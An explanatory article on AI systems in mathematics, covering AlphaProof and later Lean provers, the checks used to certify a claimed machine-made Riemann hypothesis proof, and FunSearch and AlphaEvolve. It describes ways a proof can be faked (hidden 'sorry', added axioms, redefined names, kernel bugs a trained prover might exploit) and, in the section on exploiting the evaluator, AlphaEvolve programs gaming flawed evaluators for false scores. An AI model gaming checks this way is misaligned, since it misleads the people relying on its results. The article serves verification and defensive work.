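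AlphaProof's version is dozens of dense lines long. It forms a matrix from two of the points, shows that the determinant is zero to get a direction perpendicular to both, and splits into cases by the side on which each remaining point lies. The idea is the same, but a reader has to find it among long sums of coordinates and hypotheses with names like `and` and `and'`. The proof starts by showing that the determinant of a matrix of zeros is zero, which the argument doesn't seem to need. Another of the five proofs, about an integral, includes a case for there being no real numbers, which is impossible.

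Lean accepts these proofs just as it accepts the short one, and nothing in training rewarded clarity. The reward subtracts one point per tactic, however much the tactic does, which may encourage AlphaProof to write crowded lines. Software can remove some of the clutter. Kripner and Straka's prover deletes steps one at a time and checks in Lean that the rest still works. In one training run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Its proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to three.

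### Successors and an open version

Newer provers still use Lean, but many have dropped AlphaProof's step-by-step tree. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that some replace explicit search with reasoning inside a language model. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a model that proves lemmas, or intermediate results, and then combines them. People can follow its progress by seeing which lemmas it has proved and which it still lacks. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover solves 99.6% of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. This matches AlphaProof's best score, so the set can no longer distinguish the strongest systems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) divides the work between a model that sketches a proof as a list of lemmas and an agent that learned by trial and error to prove them with Lean and other tools.

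At the 2025 Olympiad, ByteDance's system solved four of the six problems. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five, written by its system Aristotle, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Aristotle can also work as an assistant. A person states the lemmas in Lean, and Aristotle tries to prove them without changing the rest of the code. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) used it this way for much of a proof about a fast method of multiplying large numbers.

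Whole research papers are harder. *LeanMarathon* (2026) gave Aristotle two papers along with the theorems to prove. After 40 hours on one, Aristotle had written 751 lines of Lean and left the two deepest parts unproved. After 24 hours on the other, it had written a single statement with no proof. LeanMarathon's system completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. LeanMarathon is a competing system, but anyone can easily confirm a gap in a Lean proof.

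AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, proved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam's time limit (Axiom, *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything*, 2026). The proofs are long, and the one for problem A3 has 1,333 lines, 78 theorems and 1,701 tactics (Axiom Math, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*). By May 2026, the company said, five leading journals had accepted its system's proofs together with articles by human authors (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). In July, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures ran his own unofficial test of several systems on that year's Olympiad and gave Axiom Math's a perfect 42 (HotNews.ro, *Premieră*, 2026). Provers have also begun to settle open questions, including 9 of 353 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Chaudhuri, *Advancing Mathematics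 Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

Outsiders can check any proof that DeepMind publishes by running it through Lean, but they can't rerun AlphaProof, because the company has released neither its training data nor working code. AlphaProof's success rates therefore rest on DeepMind's own report. NanoProof partly fills this gap. Kripner and Straka trained its network of 1 billion weights on about 97,000 translated statements, with 45 hours of practice on eight graphics processors, and released everything needed to repeat the work. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts at each, while AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total, or 17,000 times as much counting only its main training phase. NanoProof confirms that the method works on a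 small scale, but it can't yet solve Olympiad or Putnam problems, so it can't be used to test DeepMind's results on them.

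## Checking a machine-made Lean proof

A mathematician who receives a Lean proof from a system like AlphaProof doesn't need to trust the network that found it, but does need to check more than whether Lean reported errors. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warned that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

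Many people ran these checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released on 20 November 2026. Alpöge published a four-page note and a 14-part archive of Lean code, but no paper. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files), according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of the checks. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

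The checks answer five questions, best taken in this order:

| Question | Error it catches | What a reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what people meant? | A proof of an easier or different claim | The people who read the statement and its definitions |
| Does everything compile with no gaps? | Broken code, files left out, skipped proofs | The build settings and Lean's own report |
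| Which axioms does the proof use? | A claim assumed instead of proved | Lean's three standard axioms |
| Is the theorem identical to a statement fixed beforehand? | A changed definition behind a familiar name | The comparison program |
| Do independent kernels accept an exported copy? | A proof that exploits a bug in Lean, or code that tampers with it | The logic that the kernels share, and the hardware |

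### What the formal statement says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would give the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which amounts to

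`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2`

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula excludes 1 because Lean functions return a value for every input, so Mathlib had to give zeta some value at 1, where the usual zeta function is undefined.

Suppose a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis included the extra condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. Zeta has no zeros there, so the theorem would be true, easy to prove and useless. Now suppose the statement defined zeta by the infinite sum alone. Lean gives the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so this function would be zero at s = 0.3 and the theorem would be false. Someone is likely to notice the second mistake, because nobody can prove the theorem and a prover may find the counterexample.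 The first is more dangerous, because it makes the theorem easier to prove and the result looks like a success.

Using a prover to look for bad translations has the same bias. Refutation finds only false statements and misses those that are true but easier than the original problem, so the share of statements a prover refutes is a lower bound on the share that are mistranslated.

For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had fixed the statement before Alpöge had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a project to add the theory of zeta and related functions to Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it carefully. Few theorems have this advantage. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim a Lean proof, calls for a Lean expert to confirm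 the statement of any theorem that isn't already in Mathlib. It also warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. Another beginner's mistake is to confuse stating a claim with proving it. Lean accepts "2 + 2 = 5" as a statement even though it is false.

Volunteers also tested the statement through one of its consequences. Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

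σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Maier, Alpöge's theorem together with an existing formalization yields a Lean proof of it. This is good evidence that Mathlib's definition of zeta is right, because a wrong definition would be unlikely to lead to the correct inequality. A reader can also check what Robin's inequality says without knowing anything about complex numbers.

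The headline claim is broader than what the code proves in one respect. Four further theorems in the archive extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge called this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians often use that name for a hypothesis about much broader families of functions, which these theorems don't cover.

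### Compiling everything, with no gaps

Most of Lean's code belongs to the elaborator, which turns tactics into the detailed proof terms that the kernel checks. The usual command, `lake build`, compiles the files that a project's main file imports. If those imports omit the file with the main theorem, the build can finish without errors and without checking the theorem. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) records an extreme case from April 2025, when a user announced a formalization of the Riemann hypothesis and said that it compiled. Another user, Eric Wieser, replied that the project's settings were wrong and that the build command "does nothing".

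A build can also succeed with missing proofs. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, so that they can sketch an argument and fill in the steps later, and only warns about each one. Volunteers searched the text of Alpöge's archive and found no `sorry`, but a text search can miss code that other code generates. Checking a theorem's list of axioms is a better test, because the list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem relies on a `sorry`.

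All 175,187 modules in Alpöge's archive compiled without errors, and dozens of people repeated the build and obtained the same exported proof. They found that one module compiles slightly differently each time, though its proof stays the same. They also found that some of the code uses tactics that skip the elaborator's usual checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. This is sound in principle, because the kernel determines whether a proof is accepted, but an error in the kernel would matter more.

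Compiling a Lean project also runs any custom tactics it contains. These tactics are programs, so anyone who compiles a stranger's archive runs the stranger's code. Malicious code could, for example, change the messages that Lean prints. One volunteer build therefore ran in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, and produced exactly the same export as the original.

### The axioms behind the proof

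Every proof rests on some assumptions, and Lean's command `#print axioms` lists those behind a given theorem. The Lean community's checklist allows three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any non-empty collection.
- `Quot.sound`: it is possible to treat related objects as one, as people do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

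An author could add the line `axiom cheat : RiemannHypothesis` and then "prove" the hypothesis by citing `cheat`. The file would compile without errors, but `cheat` would appear in the list of axioms. An author can also add a false axiom by accident. For example, "for every natural number n, n − 1 + 1 = n" is false in Lean, although it holds in ordinary arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. Setting n = 0 in the axiom then gives 1 = 0, a contradiction from which Lean can prove anything. A reviewer should therefore reject any unfamiliar axiom unless someone has proved it separately.

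Sutherland found that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge's argument draws on many areas of number theory. In a journal article he could have cited other people's papers for the results he needed, but the archive proves all of those that Mathlib doesn't contain, which presumably accounts for some of its length.

### Comparing the theorem with a statement fixed beforehand

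The last line of a Lean proof may contain the name `RiemannHypothesis` and still mean something else. An author can override Lean's definitions of the natural numbers or addition and then prove a theorem that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would find such a change by reading an archive of 175,187 modules.

To solve this, someone else writes a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem. A program then compares this statement with the one the archive proves, including the definitions they use. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this for the Riemann hypothesis with two independent tools, and both found the statements identical. The tools were `comparator`, developed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, and a comparison mode in the proof checker con-leche, which also matched the other four main theorems. Volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files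 in use were byte-for-byte the same as the official ones.

After this comparison, a reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved needs to read only the short file and the Mathlib definitions it uses. The proof's validity still depends on the archive's 17 million lines, but a kernel can check those.

### Independent kernels and an exported copy

Lean can export a finished proof as a file of definitions and proof terms, with no tactics and nothing that runs. The Lean and Mathlib communities call this export inert, because malicious code in the original archive can't affect a program that only reads the file. Other kernels can then check the export without using Lean's own software. The results for the Riemann proof on the morning of 22 November were as follows:

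| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each of the 175,187 modules | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Each of the 175,187 modules | Accepted; five needed a higher limit on computation |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | The full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | The full export | Accepted |
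| Lean's own kernel, in its default and "paranoid" versions | The full export | Still running |
| `comparator`, with its kernel stages | The main proof from start to finish | Still running |

The joint statement of 21 November listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but the log a day later showed the kernel's run over the full export as unfinished, as *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also reports. The communities may have meant the module-by-module check, which had finished. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* says that all the kernels accepted the proof, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of run. The open items are a small concern, because no checker had rejected the proof and three others had accepted the full export. `comparator` had also completed a full run on Robin's inequality, which depends on the Riemann proof. Still, Buzzard had said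 that he was waiting for the run on the main proof.

Checking a proof with several kernels is safer than with one, because kernels are programs and have bugs. The worst kind, a soundness bug, lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers published a post-mortem on one in August 2026. Such a bug might never affect a human mathematician, who has no reason to write the strange code that triggers it. A neural network is a greater risk, because training may reward it for every proof that Lean accepts. If the network happened to exploit a kernel bug, training would encourage it to do so again.

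A false proof would have to exploit a flaw shared by all the checkers to get past them. Having different people write the checkers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because they all implement the same logic. If that logic were inconsistent, the checkers could all apply its rules correctly and still accept a false theorem.

The con-leche and con-ron checkers address this possibility. Each comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. Anyone who trusts set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic. The remaining risks are an error in the proof about the checker, a fault in the compiler used to build the checker, and a hardware fault. Hardware faults are easy to rule out by running the check on another machine. According to Maier, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that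 "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". That seems right for the validity of the proof, given how many separate programs agree.

### When the paper and the code disagree

None of these five checks shows whether Lean code matches the argument in the paper released with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper with Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the code doesn't correspond to the paper's argument, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

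If Hansen is right, the formal statement is correct and so is the theorem. But the Lean code doesn't support the paper's argument, which no kernel has checked, so the paper could still contain a serious mistake. OpenAI retracted three papers from its October release over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A mathematician who studies the Navier–Stokes paper to learn a new method may be studying an argument nobody has verified.

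A reviewer can look for this mismatch by searching the Lean code for each of a paper's main intermediate claims. If the paper's central lemma has no counterpart in the code, the two proofs probably use different arguments. This search is slow work for an expert. A company that publishes both the paper and the Lean code can do it much more easily, because it can ask for a proof in which each lemma cites its formal version.

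Outsiders can't run these checks on a proof they haven't seen. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Certified but not understood

The Riemann checks established that a theorem is true but did not explain why. Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He supplied the direction of the research and credits Claude with the decisive idea. That idea adapts a method Stepanov used to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, replacing a step that has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. The note describes the rest of the argument only in fragments.

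Accounts of the proof's length have been unreliable. Alpöge wrote in his note that a version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said this surprised him more than the claim itself. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. He had made the Lean version long on purpose, since he didn't expect to produce anything readable, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team it doesn't name had already cut the code to about 76,000 lines. If that is accurate, the shorter version has less than half a percent of the original lines.

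Some mathematicians objected to the release. In a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own incomplete 900-page proof on the same day. Masullo had written it without AI over almost 12 years, and Conrad found it credible. Its readers can follow the ideas but have to judge the logic for themselves, whereas Alpöge's readers can rely on Lean for the logic but have trouble following the ideas.

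The complaint has to do with why mathematicians wanted a proof. They already believed the hypothesis was true, and thousands of published results assume it. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. A certificate confirms the results that depend on the hypothesis but doesn't give mathematicians the new ideas they hoped to use elsewhere.

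Proofs have been certified before they were understood. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, the twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check the proof by machine. The Riemann checks took days because the formal proof already existed, whereas Hales's team had to write theirs.

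A closer precedent began in 2020, when Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had doubts about it. According to slides published by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. People wrote that formalization step by step and used Lean as a guide through the argument. Alpöge's archive has no comments and hundreds of thousands of lemmas that nobody has sorted by importance, so it is much less useful as a guide.

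A formal proof is still a better starting point than a doubtful one, because people can simplify it and use Lean to check that it still works after each change. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has published a draft explanation of the methods for other mathematicians, and Alpöge plans a proper write-up. Five weeks before the Riemann announcement, seven specialists in formalization worried in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) about what would happen if such work were left until later. They wrote that a large, coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematics, but that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

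The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a kernel check before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must have generally accepted the solution by then. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

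## Searching for programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Lean's kernel can check a proof of any theorem that people can state in Lean. For many other problems, people can write an evaluator, a short program that scores proposed answers to that one problem. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to use such evaluators. In both systems, a language model writes candidate programs, and the evaluator runs each one and scores its output. The evaluator defines what counts as a good answer, so if it contains a mistake, the search will favour programs that score higher because of it.

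### How FunSearch improves one function

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, start from two pieces of code that a person writes, an evaluator and a skeleton. The skeleton is a program that is complete except for one crucial function. On the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of vectors that obeys a certain rule, the skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities, and the first version of that function gives every vector the same priority.

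The language model, a Google coding model called Codey, received no extra training for these problems. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of score, followed by the empty header of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. The evaluator runs the new version and saves it with its score unless it is too slow, uses too much memory or returns something invalid. An experiment uses about a million samples from the model.

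FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, called islands, so that one mediocre idea can't take over the search. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and then a group of programs with identical scores. The chance of picking a group with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), so a group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked when T is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when T is 0.1. T falls as an island fills up and then jumps back, so the search alternates between sampling varied programs and concentrating on the best. Within a group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands with the weakest best programs and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.

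### A cap set anyone can check

In the cap set problem, a vector is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. People add vectors digit by digit and keep only the remainder after dividing by 3. A cap set is a set in which no three distinct vectors add up to zero. In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form one, as the four possible triples show:

| Three points | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
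| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

No three points in this four-point set add up to (0,0) modulo 3, but adding any fifth point would create three that do. For example, a set can't contain (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) together, because they add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

If every priority is equal and ties go to the vector that comes first in counting order, the skeleton builds exactly this set, which in eight dimensions contains the 2⁸ = 256 vectors made of 0s and 1s. With the priority function that FunSearch found, the same skeleton collects 512 vectors, more than any eight-dimensional cap set known before.

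A checker can verify the 512 vectors by testing pairs instead of all 22,238,720 triples. For any two distinct vectors a and b, only one vector brings the sum to zero modulo 3, namely −(a + b). For (0,1) and (1,1), it is (2,1). The checker works out this third vector for each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs and confirms that it isn't in the set. A few lines of code do this almost instantly on a laptop, and the person running them doesn't have to trust Codey, the evolutionary search or DeepMind's evaluator.

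The check proves that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not that it is the largest. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

### How often FunSearch succeeds

Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found a 512-vector cap set. At that rate, 20 runs would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one. The low success rate means the search takes a lot of computing, but it doesn't make the set it found any less trustworthy.

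FunSearch was more reliable on a related problem. Mathematicians measure how fast the largest cap sets grow by the "capacity", the limit, as the dimension n grows, of the size of the largest cap set to the power 1/n. They can raise its lower bound using admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into larger ones. Every run on one type of admissible set improved the previous bound of 2.2180, and 60% found a set of the maximum possible size, which gave 2.2184. The team read the program that found it and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. Searching only for sets with this kind of symmetry raised the bound to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

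The bin-packing results need a different kind of check. The task is to put items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. The usual "best fit" rule chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from this rule and evolved a program that scores the bins. The table shows the percentage of extra bins each rule used compared with a theoretical minimum.

| Rule | OR1 (fewest items) | OR4 (most items) | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
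|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

OR1 and OR4 are standard test sets, and the Weibull columns show results for random item sizes that resemble those of real scheduling jobs. Every run beat both older rules. The evolved rules typically use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. If an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 45 free or one with 70 free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 5 that may never be filled, while an evolved rule would tend to choose the second.

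Anyone can rerun the program and confirm the percentages, but these are averages over particular test data. The evolved rule could do worse than best fit for a scheduler whose items follow another pattern. Engineers therefore have to audit such a program before they deploy it.

### What AlphaEvolve adds

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that works on the same principle at a much larger scale.

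| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One Python function of 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Scoring one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores | One | Several at once |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, instructions and papers |

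The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) calls the part that stays fixed the evaluation harness, which contains the mathematics of the problem and checks whether a proposed answer is correct. AlphaEvolve's language models, at first Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, usually write edits that replace one passage of code with another. Larger models improve AlphaEvolve's results, though they did not improve FunSearch's. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to harder ones.

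Scoring programs on several measures often improves the score the user cares about most. Novikov and colleagues suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures give the model a wider range of ideas to build on. AlphaEvolve can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. Those grades don't come from an explicit procedure, so they don't guarantee that a program has the qualities being graded.

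On most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an answer rather than construct one directly. Each program gets the best answer so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A single request to the language model can then lead to millions of attempts that each take little computation. These search programs are often hard to interpret, but people can check the final answer without understanding how the program found it.

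### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, or matrices, by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Such a method corresponds to a set of numbers a, b and c that satisfy

T(i, j, k) = Σ aᵣ(i) · bᵣ(j) · cᵣ(k)

The sum has one term for each multiplication, and i, j and k each run from 1 to 16. T is a fixed table that defines matrix multiplication. Of its 4,096 entries, 64 are ones and the rest are zeros. AlphaEvolve found a 48-term solution for matrices of complex numbers, which no one had managed in 56 years. It also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes.

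The evolved program finds these numbers by adjusting them gradually, so they are only approximate at first. The evaluator rounds each one to the nearest whole or half number before testing it. A checker can then compute all 4,096 sums exactly, which makes the result as easy to verify as the cap set. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Applied five times, the new method multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The practical gain for matrices of real numbers is small, since multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

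To score a program, the evaluator runs it from many random starting points and records the lowest number of terms and how often the program reaches it. A program that reaches a given number reliably therefore scores higher than one that reaches it once by chance. Producing the improved program took 15 successive changes to the original code.

### Sixty-seven problems, including the failures

Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including Terence Tao, extended the test to 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers on most problems and improved several. For example, it raised the best known number of equal spheres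 that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

Hints made a large difference. One task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every positive whole number d, the running sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on always stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 without help, and 380 in the same time after the team suggested sequences with a multiplicative pattern. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. On another problem, AlphaEvolve set a record only after the team gave it code for a known mathematical construction. Experts in a problem always got better results than non-experts. The team concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

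Some of the new records have not been fully proven. For the spheres, the team accepted arrangements with a tiny numerical error and showed mathematically that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For spherical designs, which are sets of points that can stand in for a whole sphere when calculating averages, the team accepted an error below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof that exact solutions exist to later work.

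A program that should work for infinitely many cases needs a proof as well as tests. The team asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets in spaces where arithmetic is modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. The evaluator tested each program on many primes. In three dimensions, Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved a formula for the size of one construction, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

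### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs got high scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. In the first problem they tried, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced a wildly irregular function with an impossibly high score. For example, if an integrator samples a function at 1,000 evenly spaced points, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of 0, but the integrator returns 1. The team wrote that it would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a program can compute exactly.

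A second loophole came from a mistake in the scoring formula. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for every possible share of links. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, which were plotted as points with link share on one axis and triangle share on the other. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true minimum curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it.

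For example, a network with half of all possible links can be free of triangles, while one with two-thirds of all possible links must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. The straight line between these two points gives 0.111 at the midpoint, but the true minimum bulges above the line to about 0.119 there. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines between them cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum. The team noticed because the optimum was already known.

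The corrected evaluator counts only the limits that follow from the individual points. Removing links can't create triangles, so a point's triangle share is also an upper limit for every smaller link share. Adding links raises the triangle share by at most three times the added link share. In the example, the limit at the midpoint is the smaller of 2/9 (0.222) and 3 × 1/12 (0.25), so it is 0.222. This limit is valid, though far above the true minimum. With 100 points, the curve came close to the right answer.

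The team also closed other openings:

| Task | Opening for a false score | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance | Corners squeezed almost together | Dividing the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders that exploit rounding errors | Counting only contacts inside a fixed cube |
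| Functions used to limit how densely spheres can pack | Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic | Slower verification with exact fractions |

Even an exact evaluator's correct scores can mislead people about a larger question. On a problem about sums and products modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve found sets slightly better than the known pattern for primes near a billion. The evaluator had scored these sets correctly, but the team concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the numbers and would disappear as the primes grew.

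A surprising score can also reveal a human error. In a problem about polynomials, the team expected AlphaEvolve to rule out every value beyond a certain boundary, but it kept falling short. When the team inspected its best examples, they found that they had set the boundary wrongly by overlooking the condition that the roots must add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two corrected inequalities.

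### Fast scoring and slow checking

An evolutionary search scores thousands of candidates, so researchers want a fast evaluator, but faster evaluators are often less exact. In complexity theory, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find finite structures that strengthen proofs about hardness of approximation. Such a proof shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain margin of the best answer. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the length of their description, and a verifier has to check and score each structure that an evolved program proposes.

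If exact verification becomes the bottleneck, researchers can speed up the verifier, but the faster version is new code that may contain errors. To guard against them, researchers can use the fast verifier only to choose candidates and check the final structure with the original. An error in the fast version may then waste computation or hide a good structure, but it can't produce a false result. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for polynomials with coefficients of +1 and −1, sampling each one at relatively few points during the search and repeating the measurement on a finer grid afterwards.

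An exact check can be much harder for Ramsey numbers than for cap sets. R(4,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees that a party includes four mutual acquaintances or thirteen mutual strangers. A party without either proves that R(4,13) is larger than its number of guests. With 100 guests there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ groups of thirteen, and although good algorithms don't list them all, the test is slow. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's search programs for these numbers use approximate counts of such groups to speed up scoring. A reviewer would want an exact count for the final party.

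### Does the evolution matter?

Simpler ways of using a language model may work as well as an evolutionary loop. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, scores it, and shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully before asking for the next batch. With equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting tested.

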